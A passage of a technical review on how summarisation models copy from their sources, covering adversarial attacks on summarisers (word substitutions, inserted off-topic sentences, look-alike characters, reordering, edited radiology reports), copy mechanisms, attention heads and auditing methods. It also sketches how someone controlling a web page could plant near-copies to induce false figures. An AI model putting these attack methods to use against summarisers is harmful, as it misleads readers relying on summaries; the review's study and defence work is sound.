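In another example from *Seq2Sick*, the source says that Congolese rebels had entered the town of Kindu, but the original headline has a placeholder after "have entered" instead of the town's name. A network with a copy mechanism could have printed the name. It would also have given an attacker more choice, because any string in the source could reach the headline, whereas the keywords in these tests had to come from the network's vocabulary.

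### Replacing words with near-synonyms

In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) tested less conspicuous changes with a program called SummAttacker. Its main target was BART, an encoder-decoder Transformer pre-trained on ordinary text and then trained to summarise.

To find a vulnerable word, SummAttacker selects the one containing the source token that receives the highest attention weight at any step of writing the summary, unless that word is the name of a person or place. A language model then suggests ten words that would fit in its place. SummAttacker removes antonyms and uses the summariser's gradients to choose the substitute that should most reduce the probability of the correct summary.

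Chen and colleagues changed one word in each Gigaword text and 5% of the tokens in each CNN/Daily Mail article, or about 35 words in a 700-word article. The SSTIA model lost 4.01 points of ROUGE-1 on Gigaword. R3F, whose training was meant to make it robust, lost an average of 7.33 points across the ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail. BART scored 35.23 on the altered Gigaword texts and 36.45 on the altered CNN/Daily Mail articles. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, report a ROUGE-1 score of 43.88 for BART on unaltered CNN/Daily Mail articles. This suggests a loss of about seven points, but the two studies trained BART separately.

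Some of the new errors are serious. One article said President Obama was asking voters to support his government's economic policies. When "party" replaced "government", the summary said he was urging them to support the policies of the "gop", the rival Republican Party. In the training data, "gop" appeared with "party" six times as often as with "government". In 50 of the worse summaries, the substitutes were on average a quarter as common as the words they replaced, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably caused part of the damage.

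Part of the drop in ROUGE comes from cases in which the summariser faithfully repeated the changed word. In an article about a wildfire near a ski resort, SummAttacker replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire", and SSTIA produced a summary in which winds were pushing a "bonfire" towards the resort. This agrees with the altered article, but ROUGE marks the word as a mismatch because it compares the summary with the original reference summary.

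To make BART more robust, Chen and colleagues trained it on texts that SummAttacker had altered and on texts with random errors. They also varied the vectors inside the decoder during training. The resulting model, DASum, scored 38.15 on the altered Gigaword texts and 42.17 on the altered CNN/Daily Mail articles, 2.9 and 5.7 points higher than BART. When trained without the altered texts, it scored 36.71 on Gigaword. These results don't show how well DASum would resist a different attack, because SummAttacker altered both the training and the test texts.

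DASum kept "wildfire" in its summary even though the article now said "bonfire", so the summary no longer matched its source. This is the right outcome if the edit is an attack, but an error if an author was correcting a mistaken first report. Training a summariser to resist changes to single words can therefore conflict with training it to be faithful.

SummAttacker uses attention, and a pointer-generator's copy distribution consists of its attention weights. Anyone who can read a log of that distribution can therefore see which source words matter most to the summary, though Chen and colleagues did not test this implication for copying networks. Operators who keep such logs for auditing should restrict who can see them. SummAttacker does not change names, so its results cover few of the words for which copying is most useful.

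### True names against other names in the article

Wu and colleagues left the source unchanged and tested whether the summariser gave a higher probability to the correct detail than to a wrong one from the same article. They cut off a human-written summary just before a name or number, then compared the summariser's probability for the true continuation with its probabilities for other names and numbers in the article.

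Suppose the summary should continue with "buhari" and the network gives this name a probability of 0.4. The network passes the test if it gives "jonathan", the name of Buhari's rival, a probability of 0.3, but fails if it gives "jonathan" 0.5. For names of several tokens, the test repeats the comparison after each token, and the network fails if a wrong candidate ever has a higher probability than the correct one.

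The table shows the share of names and numbers for which each model failed, and its other columns show the share of summaries that human annotators judged incorrect. TransS2S is a Transformer without pre-training, and the other models all use some form of pre-training.

| Model | XSum: failures | XSum: incorrect summaries | CNN/Daily Mail: failures | CNN/Daily Mail: incorrect summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
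| TransS2S | 53.1% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 40.1% | 83.7% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| BART | 26.7% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 60.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Models that failed more often also tended to write more incorrect summaries, with a correlation of 0.57. But the human judgements come from three studies, and five models are too few for a precise estimate. On XSum, the "true" detail may not be in the article, since many reference summaries add information. A pointer-generator would automatically fail on an out-of-vocabulary name that the article never mentions, because it could assign probability only to the wrong candidates.

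This test is especially relevant to copying because every wrong candidate comes from the source. A copy mechanism can output any of them, and the attention weights determine what it copies.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to give the true detail a higher probability than the alternatives, while slightly altering the encoder's vectors to make the task harder. Two annotators counted errors in the summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. T5's errors involving names, numbers or similar details fell from an average of 27.5 to 14.0, but its failure rate in the probability test fell only from 37.5% to 36.4%. The training seems to have helped, but the small change in the failure rate does not explain why these errors fell by about half.

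### Off-topic sentences in the pointer-generator's input

In *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information*, Fan, Yu and Wang (2018) tested the pointer-generator by adding one to four sentences that a good summariser should ignore to each of 10,000 news articles. They added sentences from sports reports to 5,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and sentences about the arts, sport or technology to 5,000 New York Times articles.

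Even a small amount of irrelevant text severely lowered the scores of the pointer-generator and of a similar network without copying. In one example, an article about the resignation of Canada's defence minister, David Collenette, opened with sentences about the baseball player Joe DiMaggio. The summary from the network without copying was only about baseball. The pointer-generator's summary began with DiMaggio and another player, Ted Williams, and continued, "he will be replaced by human resources minister, Doug Young". Both parts reuse material from the input, but together they imply that a baseball player is leaving the government.

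Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to both networks relying on the beginning of the article regardless of what it says. Their own network first generates simple statements about who did what, then uses these as a second source for the summary. The inserted sentences reduced its performance less, and in the example it wrote only about Collenette. But it differed from the pointer-generator in other ways, including how it searched for the best summary, so its better results don't show that the copy mechanism caused the problem.

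No published attack seems to target the copy switch, for example by trying to raise or lower p_gen. One is possible in principle, because p_gen depends on the source and anyone with the network can compute its gradients. A test would need to record p_gen and both distributions before and after each change to the source. Wilber and colleagues recorded these values, but only for unaltered articles.

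Ordinary scores also make it hard to infer how much a summariser's design matters. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) compared seven summarisers on different kinds of CNN/Daily Mail articles. All seven had trouble when the summary had to leave out much of the article, use new wording or mention many names. Models with very different ways of choosing words made similar errors, and Goel and colleagues suspect that the available scores don't reflect meaningful differences between them.

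### Misspellings, links and stray code

Accidental noise can do as much damage as a deliberate attack. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of PEGASUS on texts from four collections, including CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They inserted lines of code, emojis, web addresses and random sentences between the sentences of clean texts.

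ROUGE-1 scores fell by up to 12 points. Code and random sentences did more harm than emojis and web addresses, perhaps because the models had already seen emojis and web addresses in training. CNN/Daily Mail was the least affected dataset. The largest PEGASUS model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest but was not consistently more robust.

Some of the failures did not involve copying. When code was added to XSum articles, one model summarised 145 of them with a single full stop and 62 with "All images are copyrighted", a sentence that was the reference summary for 39 articles in the training data. The noise seems to have made the model ignore the article and output sentences that were common in its training data. A log of copied words would be little help here, but an operator could easily detect the same summary appearing for many articles.

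Noise harms these models by changing the encoder's vectors for the clean words around it and by drawing some of the decoder's attention. In most cases, removing the noisy words' vectors before decoding recovered part of the lost performance. In a pointer-generator, attention to noise would also raise the probability of copying it, though Krishna and colleagues did not test such a network.

One remedy is a filter that uses the summariser's encoder to measure how different each sentence is from the training data. It removes any sentence more unusual than 99% of the sentences in clean articles. This recovered up to 11 ROUGE-1 points, and more than half of the loss in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise type. The filter needs no examples of the noise, but it can only detect text that is unlike the training data, so a false sentence in the style of a news report would probably get through.

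Errors inside words are harder to filter. According to Krishna and colleagues, researchers studied the effects of scanning errors on extractive summarisers in 2003 and of speech recognition errors on neural ones in 2019. Chen and colleagues replaced words in Gigaword with misspellings that people had made, and every score fell significantly for both BART and SSTIA. In one text about European and Mediterranean ministers, misspelling "conference" made BART drop the conference from the summary and place the meeting in Greece, although the text said only that the ministers had gathered "here".

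If a copying network reproduced the misspelling, the reader would see an obvious typing mistake, which is less misleading than an invented location.

### The opening of the article

News summarisers learn to rely on an article's first sentences. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, exploited this reliance to keep a chosen sentence out of the summary. Their hypothetical attacker spreads a false story and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers use.

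Each summary in the tests covered several documents, and the attack changed the opening of the first one. For a collection of news reports, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the opening sentences still appeared in the summary.

| Change | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Deleted letters | 17.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
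| Synonyms | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Words in look-alike characters | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| A sentence moved to the end of its document | 20.2 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| The first document moved to the end | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

The three chatbots handled missing letters and synonyms far better than BART, but look-alike characters affected all of them. The last two rows involve no change of wording, so position alone had a large effect. The measure is whether the altered sentences appear in the summary. If it required the altered wording, a model that corrected a misspelling could count as omitting the sentence, which would make BART's results look worse than they are.

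*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which is mainly about corrupted training data, gives an example of the look-alike attack. The first sentence of an article describes a new silicon nanowire design that increases efficiency by 40%. When one letter in "silicon" was replaced with a similar-looking Cyrillic one, the summary was still coherent but left out that sentence. A person reading the article would have no reason to suspect a change. Converting look-alike characters to standard ones before summarising would be a simple defence.

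In a pointer-generator, the altered "silicon" would be out of vocabulary, but the network could still copy it. The summary would then look correct, but a search for the normal spelling of "silicon" would not find it. The network also reads only the first 400 tokens, so anyone who can add 100 tokens at the top of a page could push 100 tokens of the original article out of its input.

More recent language models still favour certain positions in the source, though the average effect can be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each part of their source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. In a collection of product reviews, 5.4% to 7.6% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by at least 5%.

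*ARC* (2025) found that the tested models covered arguments near the beginning and end of long legal cases better than those in the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group's tweets came first. An operator who combines several sources can reduce this problem by summarising them in different orders and comparing the results.

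### Edited medical reports

The most recent evidence on changed words comes from *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), which edited radiology reports and had language models summarise them for patients. The edits either replaced terms or removed the "impression", the section with the radiologist's conclusions. The models wrote both detailed and concise summaries, and the figures here are for the detailed ones.

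When the edit replaced terms, GPT-5-mini's summary fully reflected the change in 39.9% of cases, partly reflected it in 42.0%, and did not reflect it in the remaining 18%. Removing the impression section had a more reliable effect, which the summary fully reflected in about 90% of cases for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Hallucinations were common, especially after the replacement of terms:

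| Model | Summaries with hallucinations after replaced terms |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3% |
| MedGemma | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.2% |

With the impression removed, GPT-5-mini's rate was 14.0%. These rates do not measure how many hallucinations the edits caused, because a model may also hallucinate when summarising an unedited report. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

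As with the altered wildfire report, a summary that fully reflects a changed term in a radiology report misinforms the patient if the change was an error or an attack, but not if it was a correction. The model can't determine which it was from the changed term alone. The operator could compare the report with an earlier version or ask the radiologist.

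## How Transformer models copy without a copy switch

The language models that rewrote radiology reports for patients have no copy switch, and neither do the other general-purpose models people now use for summaries. They still copy names, figures and whole sentences from their input, but they use the same attention and output distribution for this as for everything else, so an auditor has no p_gen to record.

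### Why the explicit pointer fell out of use

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At every token, each head computes its own attention weights, blends information from the tokens it attends to, and adds the result to the current token's vector. This is called self-attention when all the tokens belong to one sequence. Most current language models put the document and the summary in the same sequence, so a head can fetch information from any token of the document while the model writes the summary. If the head fetches a token's identity, the network's final step, which scores every entry in the vocabulary, can give that token a high probability, and the model then copies it through its generation distribution.

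Subword vocabularies removed most of the remaining need for a pointer by splitting rare words into pieces, such as "Buhari" into "bu" and "hari". A list of about 30,000 pieces can spell almost any name, including names missing from See and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,000 whole words. Shen and colleagues had already found that an older network with subwords and ordinary attention copied nearly as much as a pointer-generator.

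The change to subwords has two drawbacks. Copying a name now takes several correct choices in a row, and one wrong piece produces a misspelling like the "Bischnu" in Knowles and Koehn's translations. Auditors also lose the only case in which they could be certain of a word's origin. An out-of-vocabulary word in a pointer-generator's summary must have come from the source, but a model with subwords can assemble the same word without copying it.

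### One attention head as the copy distribution

Some early Transformer summarisers kept a copy mechanism. Gehrmann and colleagues' CopyTransformer (2018) used a single attention head to supply the copy distribution. Goodman, Lan and Soricut adopted a similar design in *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) and compared it with the same network without copying.

Their switch, p_gen, blends scores instead of probabilities. If g(w) is the generator's score for a word and c(w) is the score from the copy head, the combined score is:

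p_gen × g(w) + (1 − p_gen) × c(w)

A softmax then turns the combined scores into probabilities. Suppose p_gen is 0.5, g(w) is 2 and c(w) is 4. The combined score is 1 + 2 = 3, and the word's probability is proportional to e³, which equals e¹ × e². In the pointer-generator, the contributions from generating and copying add up, so an auditor can work out the share of each. In this network they multiply, so the copy head makes the word's weight about 7.4 times as large, but no part of the final probability belongs to copying alone. The posterior copy probability is therefore undefined for this network, even though it has a switch.

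Goodman and colleagues trained each version from several starting points. Some began with random values, and others began with the weights of BERT, a Transformer pre-trained on books and Wikipedia. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Starting point | Gigaword, no copying | Gigaword, copy head | CNN/Daily Mail, no copying | CNN/Daily Mail, copy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.05 | 37.98 | 39.20 | 39.43 |
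| BERT | 38.96 | 38.97 | 40.67 | 40.78 |
| BERT, then training on the other collection | 39.14 | 38.52 | 40.80 | 41.20 |

Across all five starting points tested, the copy head changed the Gigaword score by between −0.62 and +0.10, and the CNN/Daily Mail score by between −0.31 and +0.79. Copying had added five points to See and colleagues' network. Even without pre-training, the plain Transformer came close to the pointer-generator with coverage, which scored 39.53. Goodman and colleagues suggest that copying suits Gigaword poorly because 53.8% of the tokens in its headlines do not occur in the source text.

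A classifier that blocks the copy head from source tokens unlikely to appear in the summary raised the BERT network's CNN/Daily Mail score only from 40.78 to 41.26. When the permitted tokens were taken from the reference summary, the score rose to 62.59. This test gives the network part of the answer, but it suggests that the network has more trouble choosing what to copy than copying it.

Blocking the copy head would not keep an untrusted passage out of a summary. A decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the BERT model here, has 144 heads that attend to the source, so the other 143 can still pass the same text to the generator. A log of the copy head would not record those other heads either.

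### Induction heads and retrieval heads

In a model without a copy head, training determines which attention heads copy. One well-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022.

Suppose a model has read the sequence 7 4 9 2 7 4 and has to predict the next number. The standard account has three steps:

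1. A head in an early layer adds information to each token's vector about the token before it. The vector for 9 now shows that it follows a 4.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the last 4 and searches for a token that follows a 4. It finds the 9 and attends to it.
3. The head adds information to the current vector that raises the probability of 9.

If the model outputs 9, the same steps then make 2 more likely, so copying tends to continue once it has begun. A summariser that has written the first few words of a source sentence can therefore go on to reproduce the rest.

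The method fails when the context is ambiguous. In 7 4 9 2 7 4 1 3 7 4, the number 4 has been followed once by 9 and once by 1. Matching the last two numbers doesn't help, because "7 4" also precedes both. Matching the last three fails as well, because "3 7 4" has not occurred before.

Retrieval heads can copy a token even when nothing in the output so far repeats the source. If a user asks who designed a bridge, the architect's name may never follow the last word of the question in the source. A retrieval head attends to the name because it is relevant to the question. Researchers can look for such heads by planting a sentence in a long document, asking the model about it, and counting how often a head's strongest attention falls on the token the model writes next.

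Neither type of head has a copy distribution like the pointer-generator's. An induction head can put 0.9 of its attention on a token without giving that token an output probability of 0.9. The model adds the head's output to the current vector along with the outputs of all the other heads, and later layers can strengthen or cancel it.

### Where frontier models fail to copy

In June 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked five leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, to reproduce text exactly (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026). All the inputs fitted easily within the models' context windows.

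| Task | How the researchers made the input | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nested string | Join two copies of a string with a random symbol between them, then repeat | 128 to 4,095 symbols |
| Unbalanced string | Draw "a" 95% of the time and "b" 5% of the time | 128 to 4,095 symbols |
| Python list | Take readings from a simulated signal that repeats every 2 to 10 values | 200 to 500 numbers |

A nested string might grow from 0 to 010 and then to 0100010. The third task is closer to ordinary use, since the model only has to format a series of numbers as a Python list. Wen and colleagues used 50 inputs for each list length and each range of string lengths, and chose symbols that each model processes as single tokens.

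Every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. The paper plots the individual rates as curves but does not list them.

These rates count an answer as wrong if it contains even one error. If a model copied each number correctly with a probability of 0.998, independently of the others, it would get a list of 500 numbers completely right only 37% of the time. A model can therefore score low while making very few errors per number. At least three of the models also used little or no step-by-step reasoning in the tests, as Gemini was on its low setting and DeepSeek and Qwen had reasoning switched off. More reasoning, or a program to do the copying, might have improved the results.

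To isolate the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues took a block of 4 to 10 symbols, repeated it up to a length of 1,000, and then flipped some symbols at random. Flipping 2% of the symbols leaves about 92% of four-symbol blocks intact, and flipping 25% leaves about 32%. The three models in this test copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact, even though a more regular string is easier to describe.

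### Copying by position and by context

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix two ways of copying. A model could copy by position, fetching the 50th source token when it writes the 50th output token, but this becomes unreliable as the text gets longer. It could also copy by context, as an induction head does, by finding a place in the source that resembles what it has just written and taking the next token. This becomes unreliable when the text repeats itself.

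Copying by position is hard because most Transformers represent how far apart two tokens are, so the model has to work out a new distance between each symbol and its copy for every string length. If three tokens separate the source from the copy, that distance is 103 places for a string of 100 symbols and 1,003 for a string of 1,000.

The paper supports the conjecture with a proof, an experiment on small models and a modified design. The proof shows that a one-layer Transformer with the usual ways of representing position can't copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers are enough in principle for much longer strings, so larger models must fail for another reason, probably what they learn in training. In a small two-layer model, Wen and colleagues found some heads that attended to the markers around the string, which could help with counting positions, and others that followed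 the pattern of an induction head. When this model made an error, its last head attended to the correct symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, spaced at regular intervals.

The modified design gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at every line break. The columns of a symbol and its copy are then a fixed distance apart, however long the string is. Wen and colleagues pre-trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one with this design and one with the usual positions, and trained both to copy unbalanced strings. At the longest training length, about 1,000 symbols, copying accuracy was 100% with the new design and 99.6% with the usual one. At four times that length, it was 92.0% with the new design and 0% with the usual one.

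This is good evidence that the way small models represent position limits their ability to copy exactly. For the five frontier models, the only evidence for the conjecture is how their errors vary with length and repetition. Wen and colleagues queried these models through their developers' online interfaces and did not examine their attention.

Ordinary news is less repetitive than these inputs, but price lists, contracts and tables often repeat the same wording with different figures. Suppose a hotel's page says "A single room costs £80 per night including breakfast" and "A double room costs £120 per night including breakfast". The words "room costs" come just before both prices. A summary that says a double room costs £80 contains only words from the source, but it is false. Someone who controls part of a page could try to cause this error by adding a near-copy of a sentence with a different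 figure. Wen and colleagues did not test natural documents or attacks.

### Copying a name depends on the words around it

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B copy a name. They put 100 famous names into five short prompts, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name.

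In one experiment, He and colleagues let the model use the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the network never produced the right person, but windows in the second half did. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, and blocking attention to the name in these groups also caused the most failures. The window experiment used only single-token names and left out cases that already failed without the window, so its success rates describe the easier cases.

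A second experiment stopped the other words from attending to the name but let the model attend to it when answering. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person but changed the wording, for example writing "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". It often failed completely on two of the five prompts. One of these listed "Nobel" with an apple, a mouse and a flute and asked which was a person's name, and the model answered "Mouse".

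The late layers can recover a person's identity by attending to the name, but copying the exact wording often also requires the surrounding words to have attended to the name. In the two difficult prompts, cutting the links from the surrounding words to the name also reduced the late layers' attention to the name. Restoring that attention to its values before the cut corrected almost all the answers.

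The surrounding words did not usually hold the name. When He and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name as it answered, nearly all its answers were wrong. Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers, while a wrong description or "a human" made little or no difference. He and colleagues conclude that a closely related description can store the name. They used descriptions that fit several people to rule out guessing, but a model that has to name a physicist may well guess "Einstein". Guessing would also explain why wrong descriptions didn't help.

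An auditor who logs only the model's attention as it writes a name would miss some of what affects the copy. The log would show the model attending to "Tolkien", but not the earlier links that determine whether the summary says "Tolkien" or "J. R. R. Tolkien". The initials come from the model's training.

### Removing the heads that copy

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, removed copying heads to see how models choose a pronoun. In a typical item, a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day", a customer felt energetic because "she had slept deeply", and the model has to choose the technician's pronoun in a final sentence. Adding the sentence about the customer cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83.2% to 51.2%. When a model summarises a web page, a reader's comment about somebody else could plausibly have a similar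 effect.

The study looked for two kinds of heads. Concept-copying heads retrieve the pronoun that belongs to the technician, and token-copying heads repeat a recent pronoun. Trinley and colleagues ranked the heads by their effect on one set of 50 items, then removed them by setting their output to zero on another 50. The accuracies before and after were:

| Model | Concept-copying heads removed | Accuracy | Token-copying heads removed | Accuracy |
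|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

Removing concept-copying heads lowered accuracy in all six models, though hardly at all in Llama. Removing token-copying heads lowered accuracy in four models and raised it in Llama and Qwen. In Qwen, removing a single head nearly doubled accuracy. Trinley and colleagues infer that the two kinds of copying compete, so suppressing one can let the other determine the output.

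There are reasons for caution about the token-copying results. In the paper's example for that test, the technician's pronoun comes last, so a model that repeated the most recent pronoun would be right, and it is unclear why removing token-copying heads should help. The paper also reports a gain of 0.40 for Llama, but its before and after figures differ by 0.28. Removing 72 heads at random from OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy by 0.22, so much of that model's 0.36 drop may have little to do with copying.

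A model can produce a correct pronoun without taking it from the text. When Trinley and colleagues gave the models no context, OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse. If this model writes "he" about a technician whom the source also calls "he", it may have used the source, its default or both.

### What can replace the switch in an audit

Auditors of a model without a copy switch have to infer where a summary word came from using other evidence, most simply word overlap with the source. If a word does not occur in the document, the model did not copy it in that form. Overlap also shows where a rare phrase may have come from if the phrase occurs exactly once in the document. Goodman and colleagues used overlap to compare whole systems and found that 4% to 5% of the tokens in their CNN/Daily Mail summaries were absent from the article, compared with 0.5% for Gehrmann and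 colleagues' system and 13.8% for human summaries.

A word that matches the source was not necessarily copied from it. The name "Buhari" is in the article but also in the training data of any recent model, and a common word may match by chance. A 25-word match is much stronger evidence of copying than a one-word match, though a model could have memorised even a long passage if its training data included the article or a quotation from it. Checking for overlap also wouldn't reveal the wrong room price in the hotel example, because both prices are in the source.

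High entropy in the model's output distribution can show an auditor where the summary could easily have gone another way. But low entropy alone doesn't show whether a word was copied, because the model may be as certain of a surname it is copying as it is of "minister" after "prime".

Even in the pointer-generator trained on CNN/Daily Mail, Wilber and colleagues found that entropy was a weak predictor of p_gen. They noticed high copy entropy at words such as "managed" and "sterling", which occurred several times in the article. Attention can spread over several occurrences of a word even when the next word is certain. A model without a switch provides only one overall entropy, which is probably even less informative about copying.

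Disabling attention heads gives causal evidence of which ones contributed to a word. If the probability of "Buhari" collapses when an auditor disables a few chosen heads, but stays the same when the auditor disables equally many at random, the first set contributed to the word. If those heads also attended to the name in the second paragraph, that paragraph is a likely source. This test requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of most leading models do not provide.

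A negative result from this test means little, because other heads may compensate. A positive result doesn't prove that the model copied the word, because the same heads may also help it identify the topic or recall a fact. Heads that copy pronouns in short test sentences may also behave differently when the model summarises a long report, so the auditor would have to repeat the search on that kind of text.

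The most direct test of dependence on the document is to compute a word's probability with and without it. Take these invented values:

| Summary so far | Next word | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | "beat" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| "The new president," | "Buhari" | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| "The new president, Muhammadu" | "Buhari" | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The article clearly matters in the first two rows, but the first is not copying, because the football report describes a "win" and never uses the word "beat". An auditor can tell such cases apart by combining this test with a check for overlap. In the third row the article seems not to matter, but only because the summary already contains "Muhammadu", which the model may have taken from the article. The test has to start before the first word of a name, or the words already written will hide the article's influence.

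An auditor can also remove one passage at a time to find out which one the model used for a given word. This works if only one passage supports the word. If a news report and a reader's comment both name the same politician, removing either may change nothing because the other still supplies the name. The auditor would have to remove them together, and the passages on a ten-passage page can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations.

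## Copy-Paste Language Models and the return of an explicit switch

The latest attempt to give a Transformer an explicit copy switch is *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026). *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a small pointer next to the output layer and trains the two together from the start. The models continue any kind of text, so the pointer can select any earlier token. In a summarisation task, that would include the user's request, the document and the summary so far.

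### A copy token and a sink

The output layer of an ordinary language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, here 49,152 tokens. Godey and Artzi added one more entry, the copy token, which the model never outputs. Its probability, c, sets how much weight copying gets. The probabilities of the real tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, form the generation distribution, P_LM.

The pointer gives every earlier position i a score by comparing that position's vector, h_i, with the current one, h:

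score_i = (W_K h_i) · (W_Q h) / √D

The matrices W_K and W_Q are learned, and D is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights of all positions with the same token add up, as in the pointer-generator. The softmax also includes a sink, a learned candidate that stands for no position. The sink's share, s, closes the copying route again when nothing in the context is suitable. The weights of the real positions, again rescaled to add up to 1, form the copy distribution, P_copy. The probability of a token w is then:

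P(w) = (1 − λ) × P_LM(w) + λ × P_copy(w), where λ = c(1 − s)

The weight λ runs the opposite way to p_gen, so a high λ means copying.

On the hotel page, a single room costs £80 and a double room £120. The model has written "A double room costs £", and each price is a single token. In this invented case, the output layer assigns probability 0.6 to the copy token, 0.04 to "120", 0.08 to "80" and 0.28 to everything else. Dividing the last three probabilities by 0.4 gives P_LM. The sink has a share of 0.25, so λ is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

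| Token | P_LM | P_copy | From generation | From copying | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.055 | 0.315 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| all others | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.045 | 0.43 |

The pointer makes the correct price more likely than the wrong one. If the sink's share rose to 0.9 and the other values stayed the same, λ would fall to 0.06. The probability of "120" would then be about 0.14, and the wrong price would be more likely, at 0.20.

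This design is close to the sentinel of Merity and colleagues, but there the sentinel's share of the attention was the only switch. Here the model computes c before it compares any positions, which can save computation. A program can draw a token from the output layer and run the pointer only if it draws the copy token. If the pointer then selects the sink, the program draws from P_LM instead. This procedure produces each token with exactly the probability in the formula.

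### A second path for the training signal

A Transformer can already copy through attention, but Godey and Artzi add a pointer to address a problem in training. In their largest models, the output layer turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 49,152 scores. During training, the loss produces a correction for every score. The same layer compresses these corrections into 2,048 numbers as it passes them back to the rest of the network, so many of them cancel out.

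For example, a tiny network might have a single number, h, as its vector and give three tokens the scores h, −h and 0. When h is 0, each token has a probability of one third. If the third token is the right one, the corrections to the scores are −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67. To pass them back, the network multiplies them by 1, −1 and 0 and adds the results, which gives zero. The layers below the output layer therefore receive no correction, although the prediction was poor.

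Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this loss in five families of language models in an earlier paper, *Lost in Backpropagation*. Between 95% and 99% of the signal's size disappeared at the output layer. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed in the width of this layer. The model with the widest layer needed 700 million tokens to match the final result of the model with the narrowest, which took 11 billion.

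The pointer scores positions in the text instead of vocabulary entries. At the hundredth token, it has about a hundred scores to correct, fewer than there are numbers in the vector. In a model with 135 million parameters, the output layer lost over 99% of the signal's size, while the pointer kept up to 85% of it at early positions.

### Testing the explanation

Godey and Artzi tested this account by blocking the pointer's training signal from reaching the rest of the network. The pointer itself could still learn, but only from vectors that the network had developed for the output layer. These runs used the 135-million-parameter model with full attention:

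| | Perplexity | Average c | Average s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.34 | – | – |
| With pointer | 15.85 | 0.210 | 0.567 |
| With pointer, signal blocked | 16.22 | 0.046 | 0.224 |

Only about a quarter of the improvement remained, and the model largely stopped copying. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how the pointer's signal shapes the layers below. This does not quite show that the signal helps because the output layer compresses it less. Blocking the signal also prevents the network from learning vectors that are useful for finding positions, which would presumably impair any pointer.

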